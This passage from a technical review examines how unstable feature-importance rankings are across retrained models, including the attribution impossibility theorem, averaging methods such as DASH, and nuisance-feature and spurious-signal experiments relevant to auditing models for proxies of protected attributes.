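$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta), \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta\rho).$$

B's is larger, so the second step uses B. Caraker and colleagues concede that linear boosting alternates in this case. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, interactions inside deep trees and the random choice of columns offered to each tree. They do not derive the concentration from these causes, so the evidence for first-mover bias is experimental.

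The most direct experiment increased the number of trees and measured how much of a correlated group's importance went to its top feature. This share grew steadily in a single boosted model but stayed flat in an average over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. The growth in the single model is the better evidence about the mechanism. The flat result is weak evidence, because averaging would spread importance across the group even if every model concentrated on one feature.

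### Stability across repeated training

The main experiment used 50 features in ten groups of five. The label was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, with weights from 2.0 down to 0. The researchers generated new data and repeated all the training 50 times, ranking the features by mean absolute SHAP value each time. They defined stability as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two repetitions, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

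They compared nine ways of producing a ranking, four of which appear in the table. The first explains the best of 30 tuned models, the second explains a single very large model of about 15,000 trees, and the third averages SHAP values over 30 models that differ only in their seed. The fourth is their own, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those with good validation scores, selects a varied subset and averages their SHAP values. The final column uses the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumours.

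| Ranking from | Stability at correlation 0 | Stability at correlation 0.9 | Stability on Breast Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | not reported |
| Average over seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

Averaging hardly helped when the features were uncorrelated, but it helped more as the correlation rose. This supports the view that single models divide credit arbitrarily among correlated features and that averaging cancels much of this effect. On the synthetic data, a plain average over seeds achieved the same stability as DASH's elaborate selection.

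The very large model is less convincing evidence for first-mover bias. It was already the least stable model when the features were uncorrelated. Its test error in that case was 0.772, compared with 0.611 for the best single model, so overfitting probably explains part of the instability. Its stability also rose to 0.967 at a correlation of 0.5 before falling, which a steadily growing first-mover effect would not produce.

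The result is much more dramatic on the Breast Cancer dataset, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9 because the radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus measure nearly the same thing. The researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the training. Choosing the best of 30 models gave a ranking stability of 0.376, but the chosen model could have a different depth and learning rate each time, so this result overstates the instability that a new seed alone would cause. Choosing the best of 200 models made the ranking slightly less stable (0.339). On a housing dataset with milder correlations, the best single model reached 0.969, and the gain from DASH was not statistically significant.

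An auditor who retrains many times on one dataset also misses the variation in rankings that comes from the sample. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven synthetic datasets with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9. For the best single model, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variance in importance and the dataset for 38%, with the rest coming from their interaction and from noise. DASH reduced the variance from the model seed by 86% but the variance from the dataset by only 31%.

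An auditor who changes only the seed between training runs can be falsely reassured by identical rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a companion work by the same three researchers, 50 XGBoost models trained with different seeds and no random sampling of rows or columns gave identical rankings. When the researchers instead trained each model on a different random 80% of the rows, 45 of the 435 pairs of features in the Breast Cancer data changed order in more than 10% of the models.

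### Whole rankings and top-five lists

Spearman correlation can be high even when the top of the list changes a lot. In the synthetic data at a correlation of 0.9, the best single model had a stability of 0.958, but its top-five lists from different repetitions had an overlap of only about 0.55, compared with 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds. The top five places should go to the most heavily weighted group, whose features should each receive an importance of 0.40, compared with 0.30 in the next group. The single model probably concentrates on a few features in the top group, so the others fall below the second group.

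Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem, which they call explanation multiplicity, in which several valid SHAP explanations of the same decision differ in substance. Caraker and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the top features can change considerably even when the sizes of the SHAP values barely change. Hwang and colleagues also separate the variation due to model training and selection from the randomness in the SHAP calculation itself.

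One experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* makes the same separation on the Breast Cancer data. The researchers first repeated an approximate SHAP calculation 20 times on a single neural network, using different background samples. Eleven per cent of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of the repetitions. With larger background samples, this fell to 4% of pairs. When the researchers then trained 20 networks, 87% of pairs changed order that often. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the networks.

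Instability also depends on the choice of score. Across boosted-tree models, 41% of pairs were unstable by this criterion with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Many of the additional pairs may involve features with almost no importance, so small errors in their scores decide the order.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) shows how far the two measures of stability can diverge on real data. The researchers trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would go by air or surface transport. The data covered 5,964 shipments and had 47 features, most of them yes-or-no indicators for the destination country. They had already removed freight cost and pack price because they considered these too close to the answer.

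The researchers trained each model with 20 seeds and compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of seeds. They measured the overlap between the two top-five lists with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share four features score 0.67, and two that share three score 0.43.

| Model | Spearman correlation, all features | Jaccard similarity, top five |
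| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.917 | not reported |
| Tree ensembles | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 (gradient boosting), 0.76 (random forest) |
| Baseline neural network | not reported | 0.38 |

The tree ensembles had less stable full rankings than the linear model because their many near-zero features kept trading places, but their top-five lists were the most stable. An auditor who flags the top five features would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the Spearman correlation. Each seed also changed the split between training and test data, and the researchers computed SHAP on only 100 test shipments each time, so these figures combine several sources of variation.

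Different kinds of models ranked features differently even after Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importance scores over the seeds. The mean similarity between the models' top-five lists was 0.44, although their accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%. To check whether the SHAP rankings reflected what the models used, the researchers replaced the top five features with their training averages. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Although the rankings differed, each identified features that its own model used.

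The rows used for scoring can also change the order. *The Attribution Impossibility* found 162 unstable pairs in the Breast Cancer data when each of 50 boosted models had its own test set, and 102 when they all shared one. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, trained models on matches from five European leagues and applied them, without retraining, to 17 university matches in Taiwan. The importance rankings were consistent across the European leagues but changed substantially on the university matches. With only 17 matches, chance may account for some of the change.

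### The attribution impossibility theorem

The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* is about a feature ranking meant to apply to every model that a training procedure might produce. The paper defines three properties that such a ranking might have. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$.

- **Faithful:** the ranking places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
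- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model $f$.
- **Complete:** the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and some other model gives more to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. The proof is short:

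1. Take two such features, $j$ and $k$, a model $f$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, and a model $f'$ with $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$.
2. By completeness, the ranking places one of them higher. Say it is $j$.
3. By stability, $j$ is also above $k$ when the ranking is applied to $f'$.
4. By faithfulness to $f'$, $k$ must be above $j$, which is a contradiction. If $k$ is the higher one in step 2, the same argument with $f$ gives a contradiction.

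One fixed ranking of features cannot match two models that rank them differently. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this check cannot show that the assumption holds for a given dataset.

The assumption is safest when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the distribution of the data nor the behaviour of the training algorithm. Ignoring ties, each feature is then equally likely to rank above the other. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. In the Breast Cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48% of comparisons between seeds. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit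 history have a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

The evidence is less clear on how different two features must be for their order to be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports two simulations at a correlation of 0.9. In one, the order stopped changing once the features' effects on the label differed by 0.2 (1.1 and 0.9). In the other, it still changed 48% of the time at that difference and stopped changing only at a difference of 1.0. The first-mover bias and impossibility papers are both preprints by independent researchers, and discrepancies like this are a reason to treat their numerical claims with caution, though the short proof does not depend on those claims.

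### The probability of a flip

For features of unequal importance, a simple formula gives the chance that one training run reverses their usual order. Let $\mu$ be the average gap between their scores over many runs, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap is roughly normal, then

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

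Suppose a proxy has an average importance of 0.40 across retrained models, its nearest rival has 0.30, and the difference between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that the rival ranks above the proxy in any one model is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. If the two features compete for fifth place and the auditor flags the top five, an audit of one model has a 31% chance of leaving out the proxy. Two auditors who each train their own model will disagree about the order with probability $2 \times 0.31 \times 0.69$, or about 43%.

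Averaging the scores of $M$ independently trained models divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$:

| Models averaged | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.089 | 13% |
| 11 | 0.060 | 5% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.6% |

*The Attribution Impossibility* compared the formula's predictions with results for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. For pairs whose gap was between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation, the formula predicted flips 22.7% of the time, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For smaller gaps, it overestimated the flip rate, predicting 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

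The number of models needed for a reliable average grows quickly as the gap in importance between two features shrinks. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, and the formula gives about 120 models for a 5% error rate. The researchers report a flip rate of 30% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50. But they had only 50 models in total, so the zero probably arose because every average of 50 used the same models. If two features have exactly equal importance, no number of models will produce a reliable order, and the correct result is a tie.

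### The prevalence survey and the coin-flip audit

To estimate how common unstable rankings are, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models' importance rankings. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

The 68% figure counts datasets in which any pair of features met the criterion for instability, even a pair at the bottom of the ranking. The opening of *The Attribution Impossibility* incorrectly presents it as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changed. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could meet the criterion, and 93% of those with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. The survey shows that reversals somewhere in the ranking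 are common, but not how often they would change an auditor's verdict.

The researchers also claim that chance can decide the result of a discrimination audit. They consider a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode for race, and a legitimate feature correlated with it, such as income. The audit flags postcode if it ranks above income. If the two are similarly important on average, postcode will rank higher in about half of all training runs, and audits of two separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

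The claim holds only if the features are both correlated and similarly important. It also depends on the audit rule. If postcode and income take the first two places in every run but swap order between runs, an auditor who flags suspicious features in the top five would flag postcode every time. Random swaps affect such an audit only when they move a feature across the cut-off.

The exact order does matter in loan decisions, because American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection. In one simulation, researchers trained 25 models on simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. This is a problem for a lender that retrains its model often, although each reason could still be correct for the model that produced it.

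### Auditing one shipped model

Averaging importance over retrained models gives a more stable ranking, because the average describes the training procedure rather than the one model that will be deployed. When an audit covers only that model, the model's ranking does not have to match those of other models. In the theorem's terms, the auditor can give up stability and keep a ranking that is faithful and complete for the deployed model.

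Averaging importance across retrained models can hide a proxy that the deployed model relies on heavily. In an invented example, ten training runs produce ten models, and a proxy has an importance of 0.02 in nine of them and 0.60 in the tenth. The average is 0.078, so an auditor with a cut-off of 0.10 would miss the proxy if the tenth model is the one in use. Averaging can also cause a false alarm. If the proxy has an importance of 0.60 in five models and the other five do not use it, the average is 0.30, so the auditor would flag the proxy even if the deployed model is one that does not use it.

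DASH can also hide reliance because it averages signed SHAP values before taking their absolute size. In the earlier example of two identical columns of test counts, weights of 5/3 and −1 gave the same predictions as equal weights of 1/3. If one training run produces weights of 5/3 and −1 and another produces −1 and 5/3, the signed average corresponds to a weight of 1/3 for each column. If the first model is in use and a change in record-keeping alters only the first column, the predictions will move five times as much as they would with a weight of 1/3. Averaging the absolute sizes would avoid this cancellation, but the result would still describe a group of models rather than the one in use.

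The models that DASH averages may also differ systematically from the shipped one. DASH offers each tree only 10% to 50% of the columns, so the trees must use substitutes when the best feature is missing. Caraker and colleagues tested this with one real feature and a correlated stand-in that had no effect on the label. At a correlation of 0.9, the stand-in received 6.8% of the credit in the best single model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% in DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share in DASH was 17.3%. An auditor using DASH could mistake reliance created by the restricted columns for reliance in the shipped model.

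The signed average is exactly right for the audit in one case, when an organisation deploys a combined model that averages the individual models' predictions. For the independent version of SHAP, with the same background data, the signed average equals the combined model's SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues instead assume that a single model remains in use, and they recommend recording its own ranking beside the DASH ranking. For debugging a deployed model, their companion work similarly recommends reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability.

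Averaging importance scores across retrained models hides how much they vary. DASH reports a Feature Stability Index for each feature, the standard deviation of its SHAP values across models divided by its average importance. Dividing by average importance makes the index high for weak features, whether or not they are correlated with other features. In the synthetic data, the index ranked features in almost exactly the reverse order of their true importance, with a rank correlation between −0.991 and −0.995. For a suspected proxy, it would be more useful to report its score in every model, including the shipped one.

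Retraining can reveal that a procedure sometimes produces models that rely on the proxy, provided the auditor trains enough of them. If one run in ten produces such a model, the probability that none of ten retrained models relies on the proxy is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With 25 models, the probability is 7%. This matters to an organisation that plans to retrain every month, because a later model may rely on a proxy that the current one does not use.

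## Experiments with added nuisance features

Adding useless columns to a table can hide a proxy from an importance audit, even if the model relies on the proxy as much as before, because some of the new columns may rank above it. In small samples, the model may also start to rely on some of the new columns. If a new column resembles a useful feature, by chance or by design, the audit can assign some of that feature's importance to the new column.

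### The largest of many noisy scores

In an invented example, all nuisance features have a true score of zero, but their estimated scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A proxy has a true score of 0.10, and its estimate has the same standard deviation.

| Nuisance features | Average of the largest nuisance score | Nuisance scores above 0.10, on average | Chance that the proxy ranks first |
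| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 23 | 12% |

The proxy tends to rank first when there are ten nuisance features, but at least one nuisance feature usually outranks it when there are 100 or 1,000. It ranks in the top five about 60% of the time with 100 nuisance features and about a quarter of the time with 1,000. The features with near-zero importance that kept swapping ranks in the freight study probably behaved similarly.

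With 16 times as many rows, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0125, and the largest of 1,000 nuisance scores would average only 0.04.

### When a model relies on nuisance features

Since permutation importance is exactly zero for a feature that the model ignores, the noise in the example arises for this score only if the model uses the nuisance features a little, which is hard to avoid in a small sample. Suppose the label is pure noise with variance 1, and least squares fits $p$ independent standard normal features to $N$ rows. Every weight should be zero, but the expected square of each fitted weight is

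$$\frac{1}{N - p - 1}.$$

With 100 features and 1,000 rows, a typical weight is 0.033, and together the features add 0.11 to the squared error on new data. With 200 rows, a typical weight is 0.10, and the features add 1.01, which doubles the error.

Permutation importance on held-out rows does not detect this reliance. The score averages zero however large the feature's weight is, as with the test counts at the new hospital. Mean absolute SHAP does detect the reliance because it measures changes in the predictions.

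In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also measured changes in the predictions. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained model that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers added up to seven nuisance features per original feature. In 42 real datasets, these were copies of the original columns with the rows shuffled, so they had realistic values but no relation to the label. In artificial datasets, where exactly five features mattered, the nuisance features were random numbers.

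The test for reliance was to shuffle one nuisance feature in the new rows and record how far the predictions moved, relative to the spread of the true labels. The table compares two models at the highest dose. Its middle columns show the median loss of $R^2$ compared with the same dataset without nuisance features.

| Model | Loss of $R^2$, artificial data | Loss of $R^2$, real data | Response to shuffling a nuisance feature, real data |
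| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | baseline |
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.0370 | 0.0713 | more than 8.5 times the baseline |

TabDPT responded more strongly to nuisance features than TabPFN v2 did on all 42 real datasets. Both models responded about ten times as strongly to useful features as to nuisance features, so each nuisance feature had only a small effect. In the artificial data, TabDPT's response to the useful features shrank as more nuisance features were added, while TabPFN v2's stayed stable. A proxy could lose some of its importance in the same way. The damage was greatest in small samples. With one nuisance feature per original feature, the two models' losses on real data differed by a median of only 0.0022.

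Part of the difference seems to come from the models' designs. TabDPT represents a whole row as one unit, whereas TabPFN v2 keeps the features separate for longer. Zhao and colleagues trained simplified versions of both designs on the same artificial tasks. The row-based version had a much larger error than the other when only one of ten features mattered, but the gap almost disappeared when all ten mattered.

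In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) ranked features as an auditor would, using 60 samples of human lung cells, some of them infected with influenza. Their network had one branch for 4,896 proteins and another for 138 metabolites, the small molecules that cells produce and consume. They added between 100 and 4,000 random columns to the metabolites, trained ten networks for each number of added columns, and ranked the real features by mean absolute SHAP. They compared the rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

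Agreement with the rankings from the original data fell steadily as the researchers added columns, although it generally remained high. In the networks whose layers kept their original size, test accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so checking it would not have revealed that the rankings had changed. Resizing the branches to suit the larger input stabilised the rankings when the protein layers started with 128 units, but it reduced test accuracy. When those layers started with 512 units, the networks with fixed layers had the more stable rankings, so the results give no simple rule for choosing layer sizes.

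The ranks of the 351 biomolecules also varied between training runs. Those with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1% to around the middle, and some that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally ranked near the top. Added noise did not seem to increase this spread when the researchers ranked the metabolites alone. But in a joint ranking with the other kind of molecule, the leading metabolites fell. Nuisance features in one group of columns can therefore push a proxy in that group below the features of another group.

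It is unclear whether such a decline is a mistake. The classification task was easy, and the network may really have come to rely more on the proteins. Claborne and colleagues did not measure reliance separately, so they could not distinguish a change in the model from an error in the scores.

### Nuisance features that resemble useful ones

When a dataset has few samples and many features, some nuisance features will correlate with the label by chance. With 60 samples and 4,000 random features, the strongest correlation with the label is typically about 0.47. A flexible network can use such a feature to fit its training data. Claborne and colleagues suspect that this is why their rankings changed.

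The stand-ins from the planted-proxy simulations correlate with useful features by design. They are not strictly nuisance features, because they predict the label on their own. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives an example in which stand-ins outrank the features they stand in for. The label is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and three other features each correlate at 0.8 with both. A random forest ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ first if they also correlate with each other at 0.8, but ranks all three stand-ins above them if they correlate at only 0.5.

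The reversal follows from the features' covariances with the label. Each stand-in has a covariance of $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ in both cases, while $X_1$ has a covariance of $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ in the first case and $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ in the second. In the second case, a stand-in resembles the sum of the two real features more closely than either real feature does, so it makes a better first split.

The score in this example is the mean decrease in impurity, which adds up how much each split on a feature reduces the variance of the label. It credits only features on which the forest splits, so the forest does use the stand-ins. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore change the training, so that the forest has less reason to choose them. Their method, local sample weighting, works at each split of each tree:

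1. For each candidate feature, predict its value from the other features.
2. Give each row the weight $\Pr(X_j)/\Pr(X_j \mid X_{-j})$. Rows with unusual combinations of values count for more, and in the weighted data the candidate is roughly independent of the others.
3. Cap the largest weights, so that a few rare rows do not decide everything. The cap keeps the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, above a chosen share of the rows.
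4. Split on the feature that gives the largest proportional reduction in weighted error.

A proxy that looks useful only because it correlates with real features seems much less useful in the weighted data. The researchers tested this on data with 100 features, two of them useful and both strongly correlated with the same proxy. They measured how well the importance scores separated useful features from the rest by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary forests scored 0.417, the value that results when a single useless feature ranks above both useful ones. The table shows the results for forests with local weighting.

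| Features | 500 rows | 5,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 0.547 | 0.656 |
| Discrete | 0.417 | 0.999 |

The method needs plenty of data, and even then it solved the problem only for discrete features. With 5,000 rows and discrete features, it raised $R^2$ from 0.600 to 0.787 on test data where all the features were independent, a form of distribution shift. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed. The gains for neural networks were small, and in two of three simulations the weighted network predicted slightly worse on both kinds of test data.

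Local sample weighting would not remove a proxy, because the best prediction function for the training data uses that proxy. An auditor also cannot use the method to examine an existing model, because it produces a different model.

### Shuffled copies as a cut-off

An auditor who can't prevent useless features from scoring above zero can at least measure how high they score. Boruta, a method from Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, adds nuisance features on purpose and uses their scores as the standard:

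1. Copy every column and shuffle the values in each copy. The copies, called shadow features, keep their range of values but lose their relation to the label.
2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow features together. Compute each feature's permutation importance, divided by its standard deviation across trees.
3. Give a hit to every real feature that scores above the best shadow.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and count the hits. Confirm a feature that gets significantly more hits than half the rounds, and remove one that gets significantly fewer.

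*Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) takes as its null hypothesis that a feature beats the best shadow only half the time. This is a demanding standard, since a nuisance feature would normally beat the best of many shadows much less often. The audit, which examined research funding criteria, shuffled related columns in blocks to avoid splitting credit within a block. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) describes a version of the test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of features. With 100 features, 20 rounds and a permitted error rate of 5%, a feature must beat the best shadow in at least 18 rounds.

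Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 useful features and 480 columns of random numbers. Boruta confirmed 20 features and rejected 480. Removing noise columns during the run raised the scores of the important features, and one of them scored clearly above the useless features only after the first removals. In single rounds, some useless features scored higher than every shadow feature (a shuffled copy of a real feature), so the method repeats the comparison.

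Repetition does not help with accidental correlations, because Boruta reshuffles the shadow features but not the real ones. A nuisance feature that happens to correlate with the label in this dataset therefore keeps its advantage in every round. Stand-ins are also a problem because, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out, Boruta uses a marginal score and does not control false positives among features that add no information beyond the others.

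### Shuffled labels

Random forests tend to favour categorical features with many categories, even useless ones. A single cut-off for all features would then be too low for some and too high for others. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, compare each feature with its own scores under shuffled labels:

1. Train a forest on the real labels and record every feature's importance.
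2. Shuffle the labels, leaving the features unchanged, then train again and record the scores.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to find out how high each feature scores when there is nothing to learn.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability that a feature would score as high as it did with the real labels if nothing were related to the label.

Counting shuffles to get the p-value is slow. With 1,000 features and a Bonferroni correction at 5%, the p-value must fall below 0.00005, which requires retraining the forest at least 20,000 times. As *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains, Altmann and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings by fitting a distribution, such as the normal, to the shuffled scores.

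Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations among the features but breaks every feature's relation to the label, so the null hypothesis is that the label is unrelated to all the features together. A small p-value for a stand-in may only reflect a real relation between the label and the feature the stand-in imitates.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test a narrower null hypothesis, that a feature is independent of the label given all the other features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed the version described here, which works with any number of features and any relation between features and label:

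1. Create a synthetic partner for each column without looking at the label. The partners must imitate the dependence among the real columns so well that swapping any column with its partner leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Train a model on the real columns and their partners, and let $W_j$ be the importance of feature $j$ minus that of its partner.
3. Choose a permitted false discovery rate $q$, the expected share of false positives among the selected features.
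4. Find the smallest positive cut-off $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and select every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If feature $j$ adds no information beyond the other features, the model is no more likely to rely on it than on its partner, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 20 features have $W_j \ge t$ and one has $W_j \le -t$. The ratio is $2/20$, which just satisfies $q = 0.10$.

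At $q = 0.10$, the rule selects either no features or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1. It will therefore usually select nothing from a table with one proxy and two core features. Like LOCO, knockoffs miss both members of an identical pair. The guarantee depends entirely on knowing the joint distribution of the features, as *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) warns, and an auditor usually has to estimate that distribution.

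### Passing a test does not identify a proxy

The table compares the null hypotheses and the likely results for two troublesome kinds of feature, given plenty of data.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Stand-in | Two identical copies of a strong proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boruta | The feature beats the best shadow half the time | usually confirmed | usually both confirmed |
| Shuffled labels | The label is unrelated to all the features | usually significant | usually both significant |
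| Knockoffs | The feature is independent of the label given the others | selected only by mistake | selected only by mistake |

All three methods train new models, so they don't show directly what a deployed model uses. When a feature passes, either the new models use it or it carries information about the label in the training data. In the earlier hospital example, this is true of both the blood measurement and the number of tests, so any of these methods would select both, given enough data and a workable $q$. Calibration can prevent false alarms about features that the model ignores, but it can't distinguish proxies from core features.

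### A fixed number of places or a threshold

Unlike a top-five rule, a calibrated threshold can flag no features, but it has to rise with the number of features tested. The next table uses the same invented proxy as before, with a true score of 0.10 and a noise level of 0.05. Each threshold is set so that, when all the features are nuisance features, the chance of flagging at least one is 5%.

| Features tested | Cut-off | Chance of flagging the proxy |
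| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 3% |

With 1,000 features, using the threshold detects the proxy much less often than using a top-five rule. However, if all the other features are nuisance features, the top-five rule produces at least four false alarms every time. An auditor with time to investigate a few harmless features may reasonably prefer the top-five rule.

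The first row shows the advantage of choosing which feature to test before looking at the scores. An auditor who already has a reason to distrust one column can test it alone, using a much lower cut-off and ignoring the other 999 columns. With 16 times as many rows of data, even the cut-off for 1,000 features would fall to about 0.05, and the audit would almost always flag the proxy.

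## Image experiments and a user study with an unknown proxy

In a table, an auditor can recognise a suspicious feature by its column name. Pixels have no such names, and the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. The usual explanation for an image model is therefore a heat map, which colours the pixels of one image by their importance for that image's prediction. The auditor has to recognise the proxy by looking at the picture.

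Most of the evidence on images therefore concerns explanations of single cases, and it can't show how often a ranking of named columns would miss a proxy. It is still relevant to global audits because some heat maps use the same formulas as global scores, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, and can share their faults. It is also relevant because every audit ends with a person deciding whether a highlighted feature should matter, and most experiments with planted proxies leave out that step.

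### Models that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can expose a proxy that the auditor doesn't already suspect. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a signal to the training images of one class, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

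They then checked that the networks had learned the signal. They took images without it that a network $f$ did not assign to the chosen class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. For each condition they trained five models with different random seeds.

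The spurious score measures reliance directly, without any explanation method. An auditor who already suspects the tag could paste it onto some images and run the same test, so explanations would be most valuable to an auditor who does not already suspect it.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map. The simplest shows the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. The other two are integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network.

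To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal.** They compared a spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
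- **Unknown signal.** They compared the maps of a spurious and a normal model for an image without the signal. This represents an auditor who has no reason to look at images that contain it. A high value is bad, because nothing in the spurious model's map would look unusual.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two models' maps for an image with the signal, and also compared the normal model's map with the ideal one. High values are bad, because the normal model does not use the signal.

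Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had similar scores, so the table gives their range.

| Comparison | Bone age, three methods | Bone age, guided backpropagation | Dog breeds, three methods | Dog breeds, guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unknown tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag, normal against spurious model | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73 |
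| False alarm, tag, normal model against ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.81 |
| Known blur | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that ignored it, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal models' maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious models' maps were (0.71).

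The methods failed on the blur even when the researchers knew about it. The measure may explain part of the gap, because the ideal map for a blur fills the entire background and heat maps seldom do. But an auditor would face the same difficulty, since a faint glow across the background doesn't show that the model relies on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the auditor defines with example images. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When the concepts for bone age included only finger joints, forearm bones and the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between spurious and normal models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but there is little reason to expect a model's response to a wrist to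 reveal its use of a tag. An extension of TCAV finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

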